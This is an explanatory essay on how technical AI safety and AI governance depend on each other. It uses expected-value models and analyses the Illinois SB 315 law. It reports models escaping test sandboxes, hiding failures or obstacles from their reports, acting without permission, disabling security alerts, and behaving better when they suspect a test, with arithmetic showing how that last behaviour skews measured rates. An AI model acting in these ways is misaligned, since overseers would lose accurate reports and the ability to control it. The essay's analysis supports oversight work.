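# Technical AI safety and AI governance: which depends on which, and what governance decides if alignment succeeds

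## What do technical safety and governance each try to do?

The two main kinds of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence are technical safety and governance. Technical safety is research and engineering to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to check whether they do. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements, company rules and norms that shape decisions about AI, such as who may build a powerful system, when it goes on sale, and who may use it and for what. Computer scientists do most of the technical work, while lawyers, political scientists, economists and officials work on governance, though many people do some of both.

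Technical safety and governance depend on each other to some degree. A law can require a company to show that its system is safe, but only if someone has worked out what evidence would be enough. A safety method does nothing if developers don't use it because it is slow or expensive. People disagree about how strong this dependence is and which way it mostly runs, and the disagreement affects where researchers, governments and donors put their effort.

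### Alignment

Alignment is the part of technical safety that concerns what a system is trying to do. Much of this literature uses the definition that researcher Paul Christiano gave in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant doing his best for his employer. If the assistant buys apples to please her but she wanted something else, he has made a mistake but is still aligned. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" and gave the stock example of a system without it, which tries to fill the future with paperclips although the people who built it wanted human flourishing.

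This definition does not require the operator's wishes to be good. Christiano deliberately limited alignment to getting a system to try to do the right thing, and left out the problem of working out which thing is right. The same aligned system would therefore serve a hospital or a secret police force, depending on which one operated it. Commercial models refuse some requests because the developer wants them to, which makes the developer's intentions the ones that matter instead of the user's. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, for AI whose effects are good for humanity. That broader meaning includes a good part of governance, so two people can disagree about whether alignment would "solve" the problem of AI merely because they mean different things by the word.

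Besides alignment, technical safety includes checking whether a system is aligned and limiting the damage if it is not, for example with a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that restricts what a model can reach. Checking is hard because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods the company uses, all of which it treats as proxies: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and at real work, and automated auditors, which are AI agents that keep altering a task to find conditions under which the model misbehaves.

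One of OpenAI's own cases also shows that the categories are hard to apply. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. By Christiano's definition, this may have been an honest mistake by an aligned system, but OpenAI classifies it as misalignment. The distinction makes little difference to the security team, but it affects the remedy, because better understanding would help a system that misreads instructions but wouldn't fix one with the wrong aim.

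### The alignment tax

Making an AI system aligned usually has drawbacks. Extra training takes time, safety checks slow every answer, and an aligned model may fail at tasks that an unaligned one completes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The entry predicts that the real tax will fall somewhere between the two.

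Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019) showed where this tax fits among the broader challenges of AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised its main slide as a claim that AI going well depends on alignment, competence, and coping with the impacts of AI, with the tax applying to alignment. Shah thinks competence is the less pressing worry, because he hopes a system with the right motivation would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible.

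For the division of labour between technical work and governance, the picture comes down to three jobs.

- Reduce the tax. This is technical work, and it can proceed by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.
- Get developers to pay whatever tax remains, by persuading them one at a time or by arranging matters so that they can all pay it together.
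- Cope with what AI does to society, including AI that works exactly as intended.

Shah places strategy and policy under paying the alignment tax and coping, and notes that better coordination often helps with both. Reducing the tax makes only the first easier. If researchers cut it to zero, nobody would need to persuade developers to pay it, but all the work of coping would remain.

### An invented product decision

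Suppose a company has built an agent that pays its clients' bills. In testing, the agent conceals a failed payment in two of every hundred runs. The engineers trace the fault, retrain the agent and add a second model that checks each transaction, which reduces concealment to one run in five thousand. The fix delays the launch by ten weeks and makes the agent more expensive to run. Together these cost the company €30 million, which is the alignment tax. All of this work is technical, and so is the search for a cheaper fix.

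Whether to ship the agent with the fix or without it is a different sort of question. Suppose the fix costs €30 million, and the company expects the faulty version to cost it €10 million in refunds and to cost its clients and their suppliers a further €60 million in unrecoverable losses. The company gains €20 million by shipping the faulty version, but everyone taken together loses €40 million. Better tests would not change this, because the company already knows what the agent does. If the engineers brought the cost of the fix below €10 million, the company would pay for it voluntarily. If a law made the company liable for those losses, it would face €70 million in claims and would choose to pay the €30 million. The engineers can supply the cheaper fix, but the liability law has to come from governance, as does the decision about who inside the company may overrule the head of sales.

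Now suppose the company pays, and the repaired agent reports every payment faithfully. An interior ministry asks for a licence to use it to search bank records and list everyone who gave money to an opposition party. The agent would do this accurately, report honestly on its progress, and pass all the engineers' alignment tests. The engineers could add a filter that blocks such requests, but somebody has to decide which requests to block, from whom, and who may grant exceptions.

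Developers already make decisions of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than the previous version, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. That improvement is technical, whereas choosing which organisations may use Mythos is governance by company rule. The rule is meant to protect against customers with bad intentions rather than against a misaligned model.

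### Governance of development and governance of use

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives one of the field's standard descriptions in *AI Governance* (2020). He says the field studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI, and therefore how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. For superintelligence, meaning AI with cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans, he identifies two problems.

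One of Dafoe's two problems is managing competition. If laboratories, companies or countries believe that they are in a race in which the winner takes everything, each has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety to move faster, even if that belief is false. Race models put this argument in mathematical form. The other problem arises once somebody has a superintelligent system that works. Its developer then has to settle how to institutionalise control over the system and how to share what it produces. Dafoe calls this constitution design, because a solution would amount to a constitution over superintelligence.

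These two problems reflect a division throughout the subject between governance of development and governance of use. Governance of development affects whether, when and how carefully developers build and release powerful systems. It includes the liability law in the invented case and efforts to manage competition. Governance of use affects who controls aligned systems, for what ends, and who benefits. It includes constitution design and the ministry's licence. The two overlap. For example, an authority that could hold back unsafe systems before release would also have a large say in who runs the safe ones.

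Dafoe thinks work on technical safety and work on governance are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They are substitutes when one reduces the need for the other. Less fierce competition gives developers more time and lightens the burden on safety researchers, and progress on safety can likewise lighten the burden on governance. His example of a complement is verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. Engineers would have to invent many of the methods that diplomats would use.

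He also warns against planning only for superintelligence. AI may arrive as many different systems and services, or spread through the economy as electricity did. It can then cause harm for which no single person is to blame, much as the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change. Governance of use therefore covers much more than the rules for a single superintelligent system.

### The state of alignment in late 2026

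By late 2026 the leading models were usable and mostly did what people asked, but no leading developer claimed to have a method for ensuring that much more capable models would do the same. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low", but raised its rating to low in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published three weeks later, also rated the risk as low. Some measures improved sharply. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 per cent, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced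 suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to a company summary relayed by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as lost ground because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and in its account of how it measures alignment that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

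### Three positions

All of these methods are partial technical progress, because they reduce misaligned behaviour or detect some of it but give no assurance about more capable systems. For this dispute, alignment succeeds when the most capable systems in use are reliably aligned at a cost that developers bear. More work on the same methods may not achieve that. OpenAI explained why in its statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. Its main technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This depends on people being able to supervise the model, and OpenAI said that people will not reliably be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are.

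OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their statement.

The prerequisite claim is that governance cannot produce good outcomes unless technical safety work succeeds first. On this view, if the most capable systems pursue aims no person gave them, laws about who may use them will be worthless because nobody will be able to use them.

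According to the conditional-value claim, governance makes the most difference if alignment succeeds. Powerful AI systems would then do what some person or institution wants, and the outcome would depend on whose wishes they serve and within what limits.

Others disagree with both views and think governance can decide the outcome while technical progress is still partial. Rules that slow a race, hold back a dangerous system or give researchers a few more years may determine whether alignment succeeds.

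## Why would governance matter most if alignment succeeds?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that alignment has to come first. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he described a "big big problem", that nobody knew how to build a friendly AI, and a "little big problem", an arms race in which one country builds carefully and another copies its code and removes the safeguards. He saw no point in discussing an arms race in which every AI was unfriendly. When Harris remarked that most people worry about safe AI in the hands of the next Hitler, Yudkowsky replied that they were looking in the wrong direction.

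Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025, made the same point on Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*. He said people do not get to "bicker about where exactly to point the super intelligence" because nobody is close to being able to point one anywhere reliably.

These remarks cover only the part of the conditional-value claim about failure, but other writers cover the part about success. *Alignment is not all you need* assumes that researchers have solved alignment and that countries have somehow managed to coordinate, then considers who would hold power. A comment on *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* lists using aligned AGI well as a separate condition for a good future. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) A footnote to *Three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff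 speed* comes closest to the whole claim. It suggests that the vast majority of governance efforts matter in worlds where alignment is fairly easy and AI improves gradually, and that they are irrelevant or even harmful where alignment is hard and progress is sudden.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises.

- Developers either succeed or fail in aligning the most capable systems.
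- If they fail, the outcome is worthless, however good the laws on using AI were.
- If they succeed, the outcome may still be good or bad, depending on who directs the systems and within what limits.
- Governance can affect which of these it is.

Any benefit from governing how AI is used therefore comes in worlds where alignment succeeds. This reasoning is valid, but it only compares the value of governance when alignment succeeds with its value when alignment fails. It doesn't establish whether governance is worth more than technical work in either case.

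The argument depends mostly on the premise that deploying unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, which *Three pillars* explicitly states as a background assumption. Anyone who thinks people could contain or survive misaligned systems will not accept that premise.

### Multiplying the two chances

Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, and *g* the chance that people govern AI well if it does. If misaligned AI yields nothing of value, the chance of a good outcome is *a* × *g*. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

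Suppose *g* is 0.5 and better laws would raise it to 0.6. If *a* is 0.2, the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.10 to 0.12, a gain of 0.02. If *a* is 0.8, it rises from 0.40 to 0.48, a gain of 0.08. The gain is four times as large because alignment is four times as likely. If alignment were certain to succeed, the gain would be 0.10, and if it were certain to fail, the gain would be zero.

The two chances have the same role in the formula, so it is just as fair to say that technical safety matters most if governance succeeds. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 when *g* is 0.2 and 0.08 when *g* is 0.8.

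| *a* | *g* | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from adding 0.1 to *g* | Gain from adding 0.1 to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In this simple model, raising the lower of the two chances helps more than raising the higher one by the same amount. Pessimists about alignment therefore have a reason to prefer technical work, and optimists have a reason to prefer governance. This assumes that a year's effort would raise either chance by the same amount, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

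If *a* is already 0.99, even perfect technical work adds at most 0.01 × *g*. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default, and whose colleagues told him to keep working for the remaining 1 per cent. The post accepts that 1 per cent of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important.

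The most similar published model is in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which multiplies "Surviving" by "Flourishing". Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, on a scale where the best feasible future counts as 1. If Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing 10 per cent, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of Surviving. These two factors correspond only loosely to *a* and *g*, since Surviving also covers dangers such as pandemics, and Flourishing depends on much besides governance. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the same argument but gives work on Flourishing roughly the same priority as work on Surviving, and no higher, because he is unsure how much anyone can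 do to improve Flourishing.

### Governance that raises the chance of alignment

In the argument so far, governance has changed only *g*, but governance of development changes *a*, for instance by making a race less fierce. In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe called the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with the extreme risks of AI. He thought that without them, perhaps only a technical miracle would be enough. This nearly reverses the prerequisite claim. I would accept "sufficient" only for institutions that could hold back development until alignment was solved.

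Suppose again that *a* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. A testing law that raises *a* to 0.3 adds 0.05 to the chance of a good outcome, while raising *g* by the same amount adds 0.02. If *a* is 0.8, the same increase in *g* adds 0.08, compared with 0.05 for *a*. So the conditional-value claim holds for governance of use but not for governance in general. Governance of development helps when the result depends on how much time and care developers take. It is useless if alignment would have succeeded anyway, and merely delaying development is useless if no amount of extra time would be enough.

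Some policies change both chances, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose both are 0.5, and a strict licensing regime raises *a* to 0.6 but leaves powerful AI in very few hands. The regime helps only if *g* stays above about 0.42.

*Three possibilities* describes how the job of governance changes with the difficulty of alignment. If ordinary training produces systems with values close enough to human ones, governance is much as it is among people, and the job is to get humans and AIs to cooperate under rules they all understand. If alignment takes effort but is achievable, governance has to ensure that every early powerful system goes through a robust alignment procedure. In the hardest case, only provable alignment works, and that is currently impossible, so governance must prevent people from building misaligned systems at all, perhaps through intensive monitoring or limits on computing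 power. The harder alignment is, and the faster AI improves, the more of this work has to happen before the powerful systems exist.

According to the post, human efforts at governance would eventually become irrelevant in the easiest case, because AI systems would replace or improve human institutions. The post and the conditional-value claim seem to conflict because they define alignment differently. In the post, aligned systems have goals close to human values. The conditional-value claim depends on Christiano's narrower definition, under which a system can be aligned even if its operator's wishes are bad.

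### Alignment by degrees

Alignment could also partly succeed. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it fails completely, a 0.4 chance that it partly succeeds, and a 0.3 chance that it fully succeeds. Suppose also that a package of laws does nothing after complete failure, but raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 after partial success and by 0.2 after full success. Weighted by the probability of each case, the gains are 0.12 from partial success and 0.06 from full success, so governance would matter most if alignment partly succeeded.

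If the laws raise the chance by only 0.1 after partial success, that case contributes 0.04 and the original claim is right again. The dispute is now about a factual question, how much rules can help when systems mostly behave as intended. Rules could keep such systems away from power grids or delay a release while engineers repair a known fault. *Three pillars* excludes partial success by assuming that unaligned AGI means doom.

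### When bad outcomes differ

The simple model gives every bad outcome a value of zero. Let a good outcome be worth 1, let *b* be the value of a future in which AI is aligned but people govern it badly, and let *m* be the value of a future with misaligned AI. The expected value is then

*a* × [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *b*] + (1 − *a*) × *m*.

Raising *g* by 0.1 now adds 0.1 × *a* × (1 − *b*). The case for governance of use therefore does not depend on *m*, the value of misaligned futures, as long as governance of use cannot change those futures. The gain depends heavily on *b*. If *a* is 0.8, the gain is 0.08 when *b* is 0, 0.04 when *b* is 0.5 (a badly governed future is half as good as a well-governed one), and 0.16 when *b* is −1 (a tyranny as bad as the good future is good).

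Technical work can even do harm on these assumptions. With *b* at −1, *m* at zero and *g* at 0.2, aligned AI is worth −0.6 on average, so every increase in *a* makes the expected outcome worse. The break-even point is a *g* of 0.5. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that unless AGI ends up pointed at a good future, solving alignment would be much worse than letting humanity "paperclip themselves out of existence". The post's reason is that ruthless people are the most likely to end up in power. That may be so, but the conclusion also requires a badly governed future to be worse than no future at all. If *b* is positive and *m* is still zero, technical success always helps.

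Forethought also doubts that misaligned futures are worth exactly nothing, and counts any future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero as near zero. It mentions the possibility of getting a somewhat better future out of misaligned AI, even if that AI kills everyone, and calls this an extremely neglected problem. If people could do that, some preparation would remain useful after alignment failed.

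### When the two successes are linked

The product *a* × *g* is exact only if *g* is the chance of good governance given that alignment succeeds. Using the overall chance of good governance instead gives the wrong answer whenever successful alignment and good governance are correlated.

A careful world and a reckless world might be equally likely, with *a* and *g* both 0.8 in the careful world and both 0.2 in the reckless one. The chance of a good outcome would then be 0.34, the average of 0.64 and 0.04, whereas multiplying the overall averages of *a* and *g* gives 0.25. Perfect governance of use could add 0.16, rather than the 0.25 calculated from the averages, because alignment succeeds mostly in the careful world, where governance is already good. This weakens the conditional-value claim.

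The claim becomes stronger if one world has a strong central authority, with *a* at 0.8 and *g* at 0.2, and the other is a free-for-all with those figures swapped. The averages are the same as before, but the chance of a good outcome is only 0.16, and perfect governance of use could add 0.34.

Dafoe gives a reason to expect the careful-and-reckless pattern. If safety reduces performance only slightly, and being slightly ahead brings little extra profit or power, the world can probably manage without radical new institutions. If safety reduces performance a lot and a small lead brings much more profit or power, governance becomes much harder too. A commenter on *Three possibilities* adds that a sudden jump in capability would leave less time to solve alignment, and that many pessimists expect such a jump to break existing alignment methods. The post's author replied that the difficulty of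 alignment and the time available for it are still separate, and that Yudkowsky is pessimistic about governance mostly for different reasons than he is about alignment.

Forethought uses a similar example to show how the value of preventing catastrophe changes if badly run worlds are also more likely to suffer one. A well-run world has Flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has Flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The two are equally likely beforehand. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they were in the badly run world. The future they saved therefore has an expected Flourishing of 1.9 per cent, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two worlds, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be. This assumes that the rescue leaves the world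 as badly run as before. That might be true of a new filter on a model, but probably not of an international agreement that ended a race.

### Should governance come before alignment?

A forum exchange shows how these assumptions turn into advice. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a member writing as sammyboiz argued that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, put too much into alignment research and too little into advocating regulation. Sammyboiz reasoned that much alignment research also makes AI more capable and so brings AGI closer, that outsiders cannot work on the most advanced models because only the leading laboratories have them, and that a laboratory might ignore an independent researcher's safeguard because using it would take time and effort. The post called for a pause, a slowdown or an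 international treaty.

Holly, of the campaign group PauseAI US, agreed because alignment had turned out harder than people thought and AGI was closer. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that language models followed instructions, by default did not resist being shut down, and seemed "a great deal easier" to align than people had expected in 2015. That evidence dates from the time of GPT-4, and Mythos 5's results in Anthropic's sandbox tests now weaken it.

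A third participant said the disagreement might not matter, since governance took priority whether alignment was hard or happened by default. The optimist replied that it affected which kind of governance was needed. If alignment is very difficult, the most important governance work helps solve it, for example by creating ways to delay AI when nobody can be reasonably confident that it is aligned. If alignment is very easy, governance should concentrate on preventing misuse by rogue actors and uses of AI that make a catastrophic war more likely.

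I find this reply more useful than the question of which field comes first. In the model, delay is meant to raise *a*, and rules against misuse and war are meant to raise *g*. Some measures help in either case. *Three possibilities* suggests monitoring computing power, greatly improving computer security at AI labs, and building norms of care in development and testing.

### Where the stakes lie and what to do first

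In the model, most of the possible benefit from governance of use comes in worlds where alignment succeeds. It doesn't follow that governance work should wait until alignment succeeds, though people often confuse the two claims. Friends who buy a lottery ticket together need an agreement on sharing the prize only if they win, but they should make it before the draw.

Timing matters because institutions take years to build. Forethought notes that the fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and that superintelligence might arrive before newer lines of work had time to produce results. Suppose *a* is 0.2, and a governance programme would raise *g* by 0.1 if it began now but by only 0.02 if it began after alignment succeeded. Starting now is worth 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1), compared with 0.004 (0.2 × 0.02) for waiting.

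An early start on governance is wasted in the four worlds out of five where alignment fails, but on the argument's own premises, so is money saved for those worlds, because misaligned AI leaves nothing of value in them. The money could help there only if somebody spent it before alignment failed, most obviously on technical work. With *g* at 0.5, raising *a* by 0.1 would gain 0.05, while raising *g* by 0.1 would gain 0.02. If the money needed to raise *a* by 0.1 could instead raise *g* by 0.3, however, spending it on governance would gain more, 0.06 rather than 0.05. The choice depends on what the next year of work would achieve in each field, which cannot be inferred from where the stakes lie.

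Putting off governance until alignment succeeds also requires a way to recognise when it has succeeded. OpenAI has warned that evidence of alignment may not carry over to newer models, so there may never be a clear moment to start. Yudkowsky raised the same problem about putting off alignment research when he asked Harris when people would start, how long the work would take, and what the plan was if it took longer. Anyone who wants to put off governance has to answer the same questions. Governance of development can't be put off until then at all, because a rule meant to help alignment succeed is no use afterwards.

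Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, already works on governance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. The dangers they listed include misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in, as well as failure to control powerful systems. They also set out questions for governance researchers to start on.

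## What does governance need from technical work, and what can it do without it?

The prerequisite claim covers governance in general, but rules differ a great deal in what they need from engineers. A rule about dangerous AI may need any of these five things:

- a way to measure danger, so that the rule applies to the right systems
- a standard, which tells developers what precautions or level of safety they must achieve
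- a way to verify that they comply
- a way to enforce the rule, such as fines or court orders
- a safe alternative to permit, unless the rule simply forbids something

Lawyers and officials can do most of the enforcement. Measuring danger, setting a standard and verifying compliance all take technical work, though much of it isn't alignment research. Only the safe alternative clearly requires successful alignment, or at least some other way to keep a powerful system harmless.

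Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. They could ground the plane without knowing how to repair it, but they needed a repaired aircraft before letting it fly again, and the American regulator did not approve the repairs until November 2020. Similarly, a ban on some class of AI systems would not require aligned AI, but a licence to run powerful systems safely would. The prerequisite claim therefore seems to hold for licences but not for bans, although a ban is harder to keep up when nobody can offer a safe substitute.

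### Technical governance work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Much of the technical work that rules depend on belongs to this field. It can show officials where they need a rule, help them choose between policies, and give them ways to enforce the one they choose.

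The taxonomy has two dimensions, capacities and targets. The six capacities are things that people governing AI need to be able to do. The four targets are data, compute (the chips that train and run AI, and the work they do), models and algorithms, and deployment.

| Capacity | What it allows | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what systems can do and how they affect society | Making evaluations of models reliable |
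| Access | Studying systems and data without unacceptable costs to privacy | Letting outsiders examine a company's model |
| Verification | Checking what developers claim about their systems | Establishing where chips are and what they are computing |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Building models that resist harmful modification |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | Writing requirements that engineers can follow |
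| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how people develop and use AI | Predicting future developments and their effects |

Assessment helps measure danger, operationalisation helps write standards, and verification means the same as in the list of needs. Some security research, such as work on hardware that refuses to run prohibited computations, would also help with enforcement. Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer, except where it supports governance, so none of the capacities supplies a safe alternative.

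That exclusion separates this field from alignment, and research in either could succeed while research in the other failed. An inspector could use a method for locating chips to find out whether a country had moved them to a secret data centre, but the method would not change any model's goals. Even a perfect alignment method would not show the inspector whether a rival's laboratory had used it. The two fields overlap in evaluation, because engineers checking whether an alignment method works need many of the same tests as officials checking whether a model is safe.

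Reuel and colleagues write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that some solutions would conflict. For example, giving outsiders broad access to a model makes it harder to keep secure, and hardware that reveals large secret training runs could also be used to spy on people who use the same chips legitimately. They also show how policy can get ahead of technical work. Governments took up watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in AI output so that software can recognise it, when it was still unclear whether existing methods could do what policymakers wanted.

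### The state of testing in 2026

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Such rules depend on tests, which are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

Testing does sometimes reveal enough to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

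But two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Employees found them during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it relies on the first failures being small.

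Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model passes 1,800 independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence, by a standard rule of thumb, only that it fails less often than 3 times in 1,800, or once in 600. Lowering that limit to once in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use.

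A model that recognises tests can break that assumption. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent. That is a tenth of the true rate, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error. The suspicions Mythos 5.2 voiced don't prove that it behaved differently as a result, but they make its good scores harder to interpret.

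OpenAI has proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade people who monitor that reasoning. OpenAI has not claimed that these precautions remove the known weakness in the tests.

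General capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI has proposed limits on superintelligence based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator who adopted the limit now would have to rely on each company to report whether its model exceeded it.

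### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how much lawmakers can require with the science as it stands. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026. It became law in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers.

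The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

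The Act centres on the frontier AI framework, a company's published plan for assessing and limiting these risks. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023 as a voluntary practice, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve examples. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to have such a framework and follow it.

| Duty | What someone can check today | What awaits better science |
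|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and review it yearly | Whether it covers the ten topics in the Act and whether staff kept to it | Whether its thresholds for danger are in the right place |
| Assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards | Whether the tests took place, and who reviewed the results before release | Whether the tests would have found the danger |
| Secure the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before release | Access records, permissions and the results of practice attacks | Whether the defences would stop much more capable AI attackers |
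| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Whether it appeared on time and matches internal records | Whether test results predict the model's behaviour in real use |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Whether the company sent them and what it monitored | Whether a model got round its monitors without leaving a trace |
| Make no materially false statement about risk | Whether a statement contradicts the company's own evidence | Whether a statement made in good faith is correct |
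| File a yearly disclosure statement, from 2027 | Ownership, addresses and contacts | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | When staff learned of an incident and when they reported it | How to find incidents that a model conceals |
| Protect whistleblowers | Contracts, notices and the anonymous reporting channel | Nothing |

The mandatory audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, reports and statements. Other sections cover disclosure filings, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so state officials would have to check compliance with those unless an auditor came across a problem while examining the framework.

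An auditor with competent technical staff could already establish most of the facts about documents, records and conduct. The Act gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though a developer may make them read material on its premises and may restrict the notes they take. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The report does not have to include an opinion on whether the models are safe.

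This is mainly because the Act sets no technical standard of safety. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Act doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. The penalties apply to a company that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer ways to incur them. An auditor at OpenAI might start from a document like the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet California and European Union rules. The auditor could find that OpenAI complied with it perfectly and still not know whether it was strict enough.

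Enforcement is weak because Illinois lawmakers set low penalties, and they could have set higher ones without any further research. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is at most 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The yearly schedule may also be too slow. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. At that pace, an auditor could spend much of the year on models that customers had already stopped using.

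### Safety cases

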